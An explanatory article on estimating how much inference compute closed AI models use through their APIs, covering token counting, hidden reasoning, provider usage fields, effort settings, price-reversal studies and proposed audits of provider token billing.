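# Estimating the compute used by proprietary AI models through their APIs

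## What inference compute is and what an API customer can see

Inference compute is the computation a trained AI model uses to perform a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A language model summarising a contract does some arithmetic on chips in a data centre, and the same model working for six hours as an agent on a programming problem does far more. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can measure this work. But most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that training produced, also called parameters) private and sells access through an API, an interface through which a customer's program sends text and receives text back. The provider controls the model, the hardware and the usage measurements, so a customer who wants to know how much computation a run used has to estimate it.

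People who evaluate models want to know how much inference compute they use, partly so they can compare them fairly. Scores on many tests rise with compute, so beating a rival with ten times its compute is different from beating it with the same amount. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* makes a similar point about price, explaining that a model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task because models differ in how much they write and reason.

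The figure also helps evaluators interpret failures. OpenAI warns in its guide to reasoning models that a model can reach its output limit before producing any visible text, so the customer pays for an empty answer. An evaluator who scores that answer as an inability to do the task is mistaking the effect of the limit for a lack of ability. The figure also helps show how many people could afford to use a capability. If a model can find a dangerous software flaw with a few dollars' worth of computation, many people could do the same, whereas few could afford a few million dollars' worth.

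### One request, from text to usage record

The service first splits the text of a request into tokens. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. English text averages about four characters per token, or 75 words per 100 tokens, according to OpenAI, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives the same four-character average for its Gemini models. Each model has its own tokenizer, which splits the text, so two models can turn the same paragraph into different numbers of tokens. The service also adds tokens that the customer didn't type, such as markers for who is speaking, and OpenAI includes these in its input counts.

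The model then processes all the input tokens in parallel, in a phase called prefill. As it does so, it saves intermediate results for each token (its "keys" and "values") in the KV cache, so that later tokens can refer back to earlier ones without recomputing them. The model then generates its output in a phase called decode. At each step, according to an article in ACM Queue, it generates one token from everything before it and appends that token to the sequence. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, calls inference "two tasks in disguise". The speed of the chip's arithmetic usually limits prefill. Memory speed tends to limit decode, because the chip does little arithmetic per step but has to fetch the weights and the KV cache from memory each time.

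A reasoning model usually works through the problem in reasoning tokens before it generates the answer. OpenAI's API does not show these tokens, and OpenAI says a response can contain from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. The same decode loop produces reasoning tokens and answer tokens, using the same compute per step. The model can also stop partway through to call a tool, such as a search or a code test. The customer's program then runs the tool and sends the result back in a new request, which begins the next turn.

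Finally, the customer receives the answer and a usage record. A sample record in an earlier version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide lists 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens, leaving 162 for the rest of the output.

### Four things that "compute" can mean

The word covers at least four quantities: arithmetic operations, chip time, energy and money. They are related, but none of them fixes the others.

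Of the measures of compute, the number of operations depends least on the hardware. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave an early statement of this rule. It applies to both input and output tokens. Training takes about three times as many FLOP per token, 6N, because it also requires computing how to adjust the weights. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from How To Scale Your Model, derives this figure.

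Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, the experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. For these models, N in the rule is the number of active parameters, the weights that a token uses. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, uses 8 of its 128 experts per layer for each token (*What Does a Token Cost?*, 2026). *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) counts active parameters by dividing the weights in the expert blocks by the ratio of total to active experts, then adding all the attention and output weights, since every token uses those. Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore uses a sixteenth of its experts but about a tenth of its parameters, or roughly 3 billion, which is what "A3B" stands for.

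Attention adds a second term. It is the operation by which a token draws on the tokens before it, and its cost grows with their number. Erdil adds it to the rule like this, where L is the context length, the number of tokens the new one can look back on:

FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 4 × layers × heads × head size × L

("Heads" are parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer.)

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and processes 10,000 tokens, input and output together. The first term gives 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for the run. Suppose it also has the attention dimensions of LLaMA 65B, an open model that Meta released in 2023: 80 layers, each with 64 heads of size 128. Each token of context then adds about 2.6 million FLOP to the compute for a new token. A sequence of m tokens contains m(m+1)/2 pairs of a token and a position it attends to, the count *What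 Does a Token Cost?* uses for prefill. For 10,000 tokens, that makes 50 million pairs and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or about 7% on top of the first term.

The shortcut works well at this length but badly for long agent runs. With the same dimensions, the attention term for a new token equals the 2N term at a context of about 76,000 tokens and keeps rising after that. How To Scale Your Model puts the crossover near 64,000 tokens for a typical model of similar width. The attention term also depends on the architecture. Erdil points out that DeepSeek-V3, another open model, uses a variant of attention that takes four times the arithmetic but needs a much smaller cache. A closed provider may use any variant without telling its customers.

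Published estimates also differ in their attention term, which is half as large in Kaplan and colleagues as in Erdil. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) attributes such differences to whether a count includes the pairs in which a token would attend to a later one. Kaplan's figure fits a computation that skips these pairs, while some other counts include them. The two formulas can be reconciled, because the factor is 4 for one token at position L but averages 2 over a whole sequence of length L, where the average token has only half the sequence before it.

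Within one model, tokens and FLOP often increase nearly in proportion. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) tested a method that interrupts a model's reasoning to probe for an answer. The probes added 45% to 85% to the original run's tokens and 43% to 83% to its FLOP, with the attention term included.

Chip time is less straightforward. Its unit is the accelerator-second, one second during which a job occupies a chip such as a GPU. Providers normally serve several customers on the same chips at once, so an estimate has to divide the shared time among them. Erdil divides the duration of a step by the number of requests in it. A chip waiting for data from memory is occupied even though it does little arithmetic, and caching and batching change how much chip time each token takes. Chip time and arithmetic differ even more for mixture-of-experts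 models. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) explains that the arithmetic depends on the experts each token uses, while the chips must read the weights of every expert that any request in the batch uses.

Energy, in joules, depends on all of this and also on the chip and its settings. Money can mean the provider's cost or the customer's price, and the customer sees only the price.

One experiment shows that running time and energy use can change while the amount of arithmetic stays practically the same. In *From Words to Watts*, Samsi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran LLaMA 65B on four A100 GPUs and lowered each chip's power limit from 250 watts to 175. They kept the model, dataset, batch size and output lengths the same. The job took 6.7% longer and used 23% less energy. At 150 watts it took about 19% longer and used roughly a third less energy. A customer paying by the token would have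 paid the same in all three cases.

Two requests can also use the same FLOP but different amounts of energy, even on the same chip at the same setting. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that on a single A100, decode dominated energy use, at about 1.72 joules per generated token, and prefill added almost nothing. The 2N rule gives the same FLOP for a request with 1,000 tokens in and 100 out as for one with 100 in and 1,000 out. The study's fitted line gives about 166 joules for the first and 1,714 for the second. The tenfold gap is probably too large, since the fitted line ignores input length and processing a long prompt uses some energy, but the second request does use more.

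### What the owner of the machines can measure

Samsi and colleagues' study is also a good record of how people measured inference with full access to the model and hardware. The team ran 4,096 prompts at a time through LLaMA 65B on a university computing cluster, using up to 32 GPUs. One monitoring tool sampled the GPUs every 100 milliseconds, and another recorded the total energy they used. Dividing that energy by the number of output tokens gave about 3 to 4 joules per token. Even with this access, they estimated the energy of runs across several machines by measuring one machine and multiplying by the number of machines. They did not count the energy used by processors and memory outside the GPUs. The result is now out of date because they did not test the compression and request-scheduling methods that make serving more efficient.

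Later work has refined energy measurement. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reads the GPU's running energy total at the start and end of a window and takes the difference. It does this because the GPU's power readings are averaged over a full second, which blurs short bursts of decode. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) also measures the CPU and memory, reads the whole machine's power from a meter in the rack, and tags each sample as prefill or decode to separate the energy used in each phase.

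FLOP are usually calculated rather than measured. *What Does a Token Cost?* counts them layer by layer from each model's published configuration, including the router and the final step that picks a word from the vocabulary. For chip time, the owner can use the server's logs, which can record which chips a request ran on, how long it ran, and which other requests shared those chips. The owner therefore has a good figure for each of the four quantities, provided everyone accepts the rule for dividing shared time.

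### What the customer gets instead

A customer of a closed API has none of these instruments. What reaches the customer is the following.

- The text of the answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a page of developer documentation, describes two display settings, one that returns a summary and one that returns no reasoning text at all. The charge is the same under both.
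- A usage record for each response, with counts of input and output tokens and often a breakdown into cached input and reasoning.
- Timestamps, which the customer's own program can take when it sends a request, when the first piece of text arrives and when the last one does.
- A log of tool calls, complete for the tools that run on the customer's side.
- A bill. OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* describes exports of activity and of cost, which customers can group by dimensions such as project or model, and directs them to the cost data for the amounts billed.

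The provider supplies everything on the list except the timestamps and the tool log. Nothing on the list gives the number of active parameters, the number of layers, the type of chip or the batch size, so the customer has a token count to use in the 2N rule but does not know N, the number of active parameters. The customer can still compare two runs of the same model, because N cancels in the ratio. Twice the processed tokens means about twice the FLOP if the contexts are of similar length and the cache saved a similar share of the work. N can differ between closed models, however, and a token from one may take many times the arithmetic of a token from another.

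## Visible tokens and hidden reasoning

The easiest way to count output tokens is to run the text of the answer through a tokenizer. This gives a fair count if the model writes only its answer, but it can miss most of a reasoning model's output. A sample usage record from Anthropic lists 348 output tokens, of which 312 were reasoning, so counting only the answer would capture about a tenth of the output.

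It helps to keep three counts apart:

- **Visible tokens** are the customer's own count of the text that arrived.
- **Billed output tokens** are the number the provider charges for and lists in the usage record. They normally include reasoning.
- **Generated tokens** are all the tokens that the provider's chips produced for the request, whether or not anyone received them or paid for them.

The 2N rule uses the number of generated tokens. The billed count is usually much closer to that number than the visible count is, though customers mostly can't verify it. Billed and generated counts can still differ. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, explains that a separate model writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic does not charge for them. The summary tokens are therefore generated and visible but not billed. Counting them doesn't help to measure the reasoning,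 because their number depends on how briefly the separate model summarised it.

Subtracting reasoning tokens from billed output gives only an estimate of the answer's length. OpenAI's output limit also counts formatting tokens that the customer never sees, and Anthropic describes the result as approximate.

### What each provider shows and counts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw reasoning of their current models. But OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one API, says that most models and providers return their reasoning text, with OpenAI's o-series among the exceptions. When an API returns the full reasoning text, users can count the tokens in both the reasoning and the answer locally.

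OpenAI returns a summary of the reasoning only if the customer asks for one. Its `output_tokens` field includes reasoning tokens, and `reasoning_tokens` counts them separately. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* shows both fields in a sample record.

Anthropic's fields work the same way, and Anthropic specifies that the reasoning count covers the raw reasoning, not the summary. Its newer models return an empty summary field by default. Some of these models also write progress updates, which are short notes between tool calls for whoever is watching the agent. According to Anthropic, the customer gets at most a summary of each note, while the usage record counts the full note.

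Google's output field leaves out reasoning tokens, unlike OpenAI's `output_tokens`. A sample in Google's *Gemini thinking* has 62 input tokens, 171 output tokens and 297 "thought" tokens, with a total of 530, which is correct only if the three counts don't overlap. An evaluator who treated the two companies' output fields as equivalent would record 171 tokens when the model had generated 468. Google's other interface, generateContent, uses different names for the same split, and Google charges for the sum of the output and thought fields.

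| Provider | Reasoning text available | Output field | Reasoning field | Billed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary on request | `output_tokens` | `reasoning_tokens` | `output_tokens` |
| Anthropic | Summary, off by default on newer models | `output_tokens` | `thinking_tokens` | `output_tokens` |
| Google (Interactions API) | Summary on request | `total_output_tokens` | `total_thought_tokens` | The two fields added |
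| Google (generateContent) | Summary on request | `candidatesTokenCount` | `thoughtsTokenCount` | The two fields added |

People sometimes misread these fields. In *2.5 Pro Preview API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Efstathiou asked whether the candidates count included reasoning. The reply said it did, which contradicts Google's documentation. Customers who followed that advice would leave the reasoning out of every total they calculated. They can quickly catch the mistake by adding up the parts of a record and comparing the sum with the record's total, if it has one.

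Some users have also reported reasoning counts that were wrong or incomplete. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* describes Claude models whose reasoning count covered only the text shown to the customer, and other models whose reasoning count exceeded their total output count. It therefore uses total output tokens as its main measure. The report covers earlier versions of these APIs, and Anthropic's current documentation describes a count of the raw reasoning. Total output tokens are still a sensible measure, since customers are billed for them.

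In a conversation, hidden reasoning can also come back as input. Anthropic publishes the usage records of three successive requests about the same passage from a novel. The first request has 15 uncached input tokens and 1,033 output tokens. The second has 1,062 uncached input tokens, which is the sum of those two numbers plus 14, presumably for the new question and its markers. The third has 2,706, which is 1,062 plus the second answer's 1,630 output tokens and another 14. The model therefore received all of the earlier output, including any reasoning, as input. The first record also lists 3,546 tokens written to the cache in a separate field, so counting only `input_tokens` would miss nearly all of that request's input.

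OpenAI keeps the reasoning from earlier turns in the context for the GPT-5.6 family, but leaves it out by default for older models. Two conversations with identical visible text can therefore have quite different input token counts.

### When the effort setting is left out

Most reasoning models have an effort setting, with values such as low, medium and high, that influences how much they reason. If a request omits it, the provider's default applies, and defaults differ. *Reasoning*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool Inspect, lists the defaults by model. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon default to medium. Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.7 default to high, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 default to max. Mistral Medium 3.5 doesn't reason unless the customer turns reasoning on. An evaluator who sends all these models the same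 request without an effort setting is therefore comparing them at four different settings.

Whether a model reasons by default can also change between versions. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud, warns customers that a request with no thinking field runs without reasoning on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but triggers reasoning, billed to the customer, on Sonnet 5.

Even careful lists of default effort settings can differ, so writing down the default isn't always enough. UK AISI gives medium as the default for Gemini 3 Flash, while Google gives high. Google's page is the better authority for its own model, but evaluators can avoid the problem by setting the effort explicitly.

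Even then, the same effort level can mean different amounts of reasoning. Vercel, which runs another gateway to many models, says that effort is relative and isn't a universal percentage of output tokens. Some older Claude models take a token budget for reasoning instead of an effort level, so intermediary software has to convert one to the other. UK AISI says that Inspect turns "high" into a budget of 16,000 tokens for these models, while OpenRouter multiplies the request's output limit by 0.8. With an output limit of 64,000 tokens, OpenRouter's budget would be 51,200, or 3.2 times Inspect's. Both runs would be labelled "high", though the budgets don't show how many tokens each run used.

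The effort setting also doesn't determine how much a model reasons. UK AISI notes that GPT-5.6 models may produce no reasoning tokens for an easy prompt even at a higher effort level. If a customer uses an update item to change the effort partway through a conversation, OpenAI still reports the original setting in its responses. The reasoning token count for each response is therefore worth saving along with the setting.

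Reasoning can greatly increase the compute a model uses. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested the open model Qwen-4B, changing only whether reasoning was switched on. The model averaged 8,728 tokens and 77.1% accuracy with reasoning on, compared with 1,943 tokens and 53.0% with it off. Since N is the same in both cases, generating the output takes at least about 4.5 times as much arithmetic with reasoning on.

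### Comparing text from models with different tokenizers

A tokenizer divides text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging pairs that often occur together in a large sample of text. A bigger vocabulary can include more long pieces, so it tends to divide a text into fewer tokens. The count also depends on the sample, so a tokenizer built mainly from English may split Thai or computer code into many small pieces where another would use fewer.

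Because of these differences, an evaluator who wants to compare how much two models wrote can save both texts, remove any reasoning summaries, and count the tokens in both with the same public tokenizer, such as one from OpenAI's open-source library tiktoken. The evaluator should report which tokenizer and version they used. Counting characters is a cruder alternative.

Counting tokens with a common tokenizer measures the amount of text, but compute depends on how many of its own tokens a model generates. Suppose two models write the same answer, which is 1,000 tokens in the first model's tokenizer and 1,300 in the second's. The common tokenizer gives the same count for both, but the second model generated 30% more tokens and, with ordinary one-token-at-a-time decoding, needed 30% more steps. An estimate of FLOP should therefore multiply 2N by the model's own token count.

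Outside evaluators can't re-count hidden reasoning because they don't have the text, but they can convert its token count approximately. They take a sample of similar text and measure its length in both the model's tokenizer and the common one. Anthropic's token-counting API gives the length in Claude's tokens. With other providers, the evaluator can send one request with the sample in the prompt and one without it, then subtract the input counts, including any cached tokens. The markers that the service adds appear in both requests and cancel out. If the sample takes 1.3 times as many of the model's tokens as common tokens, 13,000 reasoning tokens correspond to about 10,000 common tokens. This assumes that the reasoning resembles the sample, which it may not if, for instance, the model reasons in terse notes or symbols.

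### How much hidden reasoning differs between models

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared what models charge per token with what they cost to use. The differences came largely from hidden reasoning. The first version, from March 2026, covers eight models: Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, MiniMax-M2.5 from MiniMax, and Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI. The team gave them 11,872 questions from nine benchmarks:

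- competition mathematics (AIME and LiveMathBench)
- visual puzzles (ARC-AGI)
- graduate-level science (GPQA)
- programming (LiveCodeBench)
- open-ended chat (ArenaHard)
- short factual questions (SimpleQA)
- broad tests of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam)

The study compared the listed prices of eight models with what they actually cost to run on nine benchmarks. A model's listed price was the sum of its input and output prices per million tokens, and its actual cost was calculated from the tokens used. Comparing each of the 28 pairs of models on every benchmark gave 252 comparisons. In 55 of them, or 21.8%, the model with the lower listed price cost more. The share ranged from 10.7% on ArenaHard to 32.1% on MMLU-Pro. Over all nine benchmarks, Gemini 3 Flash cost 22% more than GPT-5.2 ($643 against $527), although its listed price was 78% lower.

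A revised version from May 2026 has twelve tasks, now including agent tasks, which gives 336 comparisons. Chen and colleagues found reversals in 32% of these. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the factors behind it, to identify reasoning tokens and the number of turns as the main causes.

The first version of the paper tested the role of reasoning by setting its cost to zero and ranking the models again. The average number of reversals per benchmark fell 70%, from 6.1 to 1.8. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, rose from 0.563 to 0.873. Large differences in how much the models reasoned were behind these changes. On the same questions, Gemini 3 Flash generated 208.7 million reasoning tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 generated 24.2 million.

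A model's answer can show little of its hidden reasoning. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved one AIME problem and gave nearly identical explanations.

| | Reasoning tokens | Visible tokens | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 461 | 562 | 1,023 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11,749 | 586 | 12,335 |

These numbers come from the figure in Chen and colleagues' paper. The paper's text mistakenly gives 562, GPT-5.2's visible token count, as its reasoning token count. The visible answers differ in length by 4%, but the total outputs differ by a factor of twelve. An evaluator who counted only visible tokens would conclude that the models did about the same amount of work. Total output is 1.8 times the visible count for GPT-5.2 and 21 times for Gemini 3 Flash, so no single correction fits both. A twelvefold gap in tokens need not mean a twelvefold gap in compute. If Gemini 3 Flash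 had a twelfth of GPT-5.2's active parameters, the 2N rule would give about the same FLOP for both outputs.

The study is weaker as a comparison of models because they ran at different reasoning settings. GPT-5.2 ran at high effort, GPT-5 Mini at medium, and Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning turned off. The most extreme reversal, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, compares a model that was reasoning with one that wasn't. In the published costs, 25 of the 55 reversals involve Claude Haiku 4.5. Without it, 30 of 189 comparisons reverse, or about 16%. Reversals are still common among models that reason, but the setting accounts for a good part of the headline figure. This is another reason to record the setting when estimating compute.

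The amount of reasoning also varies between identical requests. Chen and colleagues ran the AIME questions five more times on three of the models, giving six runs per question. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest. The largest ratio was 9.7, for GPT-5 Mini, compared with 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. The repeats were run on different days from the original, so changes in the service could have contributed.

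This variation matters most for estimates of single runs. Chen and colleagues put the average standard deviation for a question at 29% of its mean. If 60 questions are about equally long and vary independently, the standard deviation of their total is about 4% of the mean total (29% divided by the square root of 60). A few very long runs can make this percentage larger.

Prompt length doesn't help much in predicting the cost of a query. Predictions based on it had an average error of $0.0394, compared with $0.0398 for guessing each model's average cost. Looking up the costs of similar earlier questions reduced the error to $0.0306.

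### Several attempts behind one answer

Some services may run several attempts at a problem in parallel, then select one or combine them into a single answer for the customer. Suppose a service makes eight attempts of 10,000 tokens each and returns the best. It has generated 80,000 tokens, plus any needed for the selection. The provider could list all 80,000 in the usage record, or list only the 10,000 from the chosen attempt and charge a higher price per token to cover the others. The bill could be the same either way, but in the second case the billed count would be an eighth of the generated count.

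OpenAI offers a pro mode for its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models that does more work per request than the standard mode. According to OpenAI, the mode "aggregates the model work performed to produce the final answer" and charges for those tokens at the model's standard rates. This suggests that the record includes the extra work in one total. The description doesn't specify whether the work consists of parallel attempts or whether the total includes attempts that contributed nothing to the answer. It also doesn't cover OpenAI's older Pro models, which keep their own behaviour and prices.

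xAI's Grok 4.20 has a multi-agent version in which the effort setting controls how many agents work together, according to UK AISI. On this model, a change in effort can change the number of parallel workers as well as the length of the reasoning. The evaluator needs to establish whether the usage record covers all the agents before using it to compare settings.

A simple test is to send the same few dozen prompts in both modes, or with different numbers of agents, and compare the billed output, answer length and price per token. If billed output rises several times over while the answers stay about the same length, the count includes some of the hidden work. If billed output hardly changes but the price per token is much higher, the count may cover only the attempt the customer received. The test can reveal missing attempts, but it can't prove that the count is complete.

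### When visible tokens are enough

The number of visible tokens is a reasonable substitute for the output count when reasoning is off. Many of the strongest models no longer let users turn reasoning off, including GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.2 models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to UK AISI, users can still turn it off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and in Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below.

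A model may still be reasoning when its response shows no reasoning. Vercel, for example, has an option that removes reasoning from the response without turning it off. Low settings can also leave some output hidden. Google warns that "minimal" doesn't guarantee that a Gemini model won't reason. The lowest setting on Claude Sonnet 5.5 still produces progress updates between tool calls, which the customer sees only in summary. Researchers should therefore rely on the visible text only if the usage record shows zero reasoning tokens. In an agent run, the count also has to include the text of tool calls, which the model generates too.

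An evaluator can also estimate billed output from visible tokens after measuring the ratio between them for a particular model and type of task. This is useful for old transcripts whose usage records no longer exist. The evaluator runs a pilot with the same model version, effort setting, prompts and tools as the transcripts, then divides total billed output tokens by total visible tokens. If 50 pilot tasks produce 40,000 visible tokens and 300,000 billed ones, the ratio is 7.5, and a set of transcripts with 100,000 visible tokens would correspond to about 750,000 billed tokens. Repeating the calculation on random halves of the pilot shows how stable the ratio is. If one half gives 5 and the other 10, the evaluator should report a wide range or run a larger pilot.

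The ratio from one kind of task may be badly wrong for another. The costs reported by Chen and colleagues imply that Gemini 3 Flash cost about 7.3 cents per question on MMLU-Pro and 0.4 cents on SimpleQA, a nineteenfold difference. GPT-5.2 cost slightly less on MMLU-Pro (1.2 cents) than on SimpleQA (1.6 cents). On MMLU-Pro, reasoning made up as much as 97.9% of some models' output, so about one token in 48 was visible.

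Counting only visible tokens can also distort comparisons between two methods on the same model. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026), which tests a way to shorten reasoning, uses output length as a proxy when a model doesn't expose its reasoning tokens, and applies the same measure to every method. This works if the length comes from a billed count that includes reasoning. A count of visible text could miss the effect entirely, because a method can halve the reasoning without changing the length of the answer.

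## Whether the provider's token count can be checked

When a provider hides a model's reasoning, the usage record is usually the best token figure an evaluator can get. But the provider writes that record and earns more when it reports more tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two risks. A provider could inflate the quantity by reporting more tokens or calls than it used, or by padding the hidden work. It could also downgrade the quality by secretly running a cheaper model or tool than the one the customer is paying for.

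The provider's gain is what it charges for the reported work at the advertised quality, minus what it spends on the actual work at the actual quality. Suppose a provider generates 10,000 tokens with a model half the size of the advertised one and bills for 12,000. If cost per token is proportional to model size, the provider has charged for 12,000 tokens from the advertised model but spent only what 5,000 would cost. A compute estimate that applied the 2N rule to the advertised model and the billed tokens would give 2.4 times the true FLOP.

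Most research on this problem uses open models and simulated providers, so it shows what a provider could do without showing that any named provider has cheated. There is little evidence from real services, and some of it concerns gateways, which resell access to other companies' models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, cite audits of commercial gateways that found billing deviations of up to 62.8%. Such deviations need not be deliberate. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) recounts tokens locally and compares them with the gateway's figures. It lists wrong token counts, mishandled cached tokens and wrong price calculations as possible causes.

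*The More It Says, the More You Pay* studies a case where the count is correct but the provider has covertly made the model write more. On four open models, each of five such interventions raised average output to more than ten times its normal length, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average. The count would still be right for a compute estimate, because the chips did generate those tokens, but an evaluator would overestimate how many tokens the model needs for the task. The paper's test sends each question twice, once with an added request for a longer answer, and flags a service if the request makes little difference. The false alarm rate on the open models stayed below 2%, and the test flagged 7 of 15 real API services. A flagged service behaves as a manipulated one would, but a model that is wordy for innocent reasons might behave similarly.

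### One text, several token counts

Even fully visible text doesn't have a unique token count. A tokenizer's vocabulary contains both short and long pieces, so a model can usually produce the same string in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus". A model might generate it as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and the customer would receive the same word.

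The provider reports the token count after it has paid to generate the text. If the price per token is fixed, reporting more tokens brings in more revenue at little or no extra cost. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that a pricing scheme that adds up a price for each token removes this incentive only if it charges by the character. If two ways of splitting a string into tokens had different prices, the provider would gain by reporting the more expensive one. All splits must therefore cost the same, including the split into single characters, so the price of any token must equal the sum of its characters' prices.

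They also asked whether requiring providers to publish the probability of each token would be enough. Customers could then challenge splits that the model would hardly ever produce. Finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently, but a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. On Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, a simple search found plausible splits that raised the bill by up to 11.2%, 1.8% or 0.28%, depending on how strictly the sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens. The model ran at a fairly high temperature, which makes its output more varied.

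To switch to charging by the character, a provider would multiply its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At four characters per token, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. The profit on each response would then depend on how efficiently the tokenizer had split it. In a simulation with Llama-3.2-1B and an initial profit margin of 20%, 92.4% of responses remained profitable. According to the conference summary of *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, the change would also partly correct a disadvantage for speakers of languages other than English, whose text tends to take more tokens. A provider could still make its model wordier, and customers still couldn't count the characters or tokens in hidden reasoning.

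For visible text, an evaluator can run the model's tokenizer, if it is public, and compare the count with the number of tokens billed. Small differences are expected because models don't always split text the way the tokenizer does, but a large difference needs an explanation. This check assumes that the provider uses the published tokenizer.

### Three ways to audit a count

Researchers have proposed audits that do more than recount the text the customer can see. Two are for hidden reasoning, and a third is for visible text.

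*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for the provider to commit to its hidden reasoning without revealing it. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It uses an embedding model chosen by the auditor to turn each token and each block into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It hashes each token's vectors into a short code that changes if the vectors do, then hashes the codes together in pairs until one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the provider sends the auditor the final code, its root. If a customer questions the bill, the auditor requests the vectors for a random sample of tokens and the hashes needed to recompute the root. A matching root shows that the sampled tokens belong to the reasoning the provider committed to.

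A provider could still have padded the trace before committing to it. CoIn therefore also uses two small neural networks, which score how well the sampled tokens fit their block and how well the block fits the answer. Its best detection rate, 94.7%, comes from traces with three fabricated tokens for every genuine one. When fabricated tokens make up 10%, the rate falls to 40.1%. In a separate test, the network that compares blocks with answers also misclassified about 12% of untouched samples, partly because real reasoning includes passages that contribute nothing to the answer. The audit needs the provider's cooperation and an auditor both sides trust. It also assumes that the committed trace is what the model generated.

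*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes PALACE, a method that doesn't need the hidden trace during an audit. A small language model reads the prompt and the answer and predicts how many reasoning tokens came between them. PALACE flags the bill if the reported count is too far from the prediction. The table gives the errors for a version with 3 billion parameters.

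| Type of question | Predictions within 33% of the true count | Average error per response | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 87.3% | 17.8% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 30.6% | 6.7% |
| Coding | 59.9% | 34.8% | 5.6% |
| Medicine | 59.1% | 34.1% | 13.6% |

With errors of this size, PALACE could detect a doubled count on many individual responses but would usually miss a 20% overcharge. Totals over many responses are more accurate because some of the errors cancel. No predictor could be exact, since the amount of reasoning varies even between identical requests, as the price-reversal study found. PALACE also has to be trained on examples with known reasoning lengths. The experiments used examples from DeepSeek-R1 and a related open model, but for a closed model the auditor would have to trust lengths supplied by the provider.

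Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, test whether a provider reports visible text as more tokens than the model used. The auditor needs the text, the reported tokens and the model's probabilities for each next token. From the probabilities, it estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text, and subtracts the estimate from the reported count. The difference, E, updates a running score M, which starts at 1:

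new M = old M × (1 + λE)

Here λ is a small number that sets how strongly each response counts. If the provider is honest, E averages zero and M behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game (a martingale). A gambler who starts with 1 in such a game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor flags the provider if M passes 20. With λ at 0.07, the value used for Llama-3.2-1B, a steady excess of one token per response would multiply M by 1.07 each time, and M would pass 20 at the 45th response. Real differences fluctuate, and the simulated audits detected misreporting within about 70 responses. They flagged none of the simulated honest providers, each of which was audited 150 times. The auditor has to trust that the probabilities come from the model the provider serves.

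### Why a dishonest provider could pass

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested all three audits against a provider that was trying to overcharge and found that the provider could inflate its counts substantially without being flagged.

| Audit | What it checks | What the provider controls | Average undetected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether the reasoning looks relevant | The reasoning it submits | 1,469% |
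| PALACE | Whether the count fits a prediction | The answer and the training examples | 247% |
| Martingale test | Whether the counts look right over many responses | The counts it reports | 50.85% |

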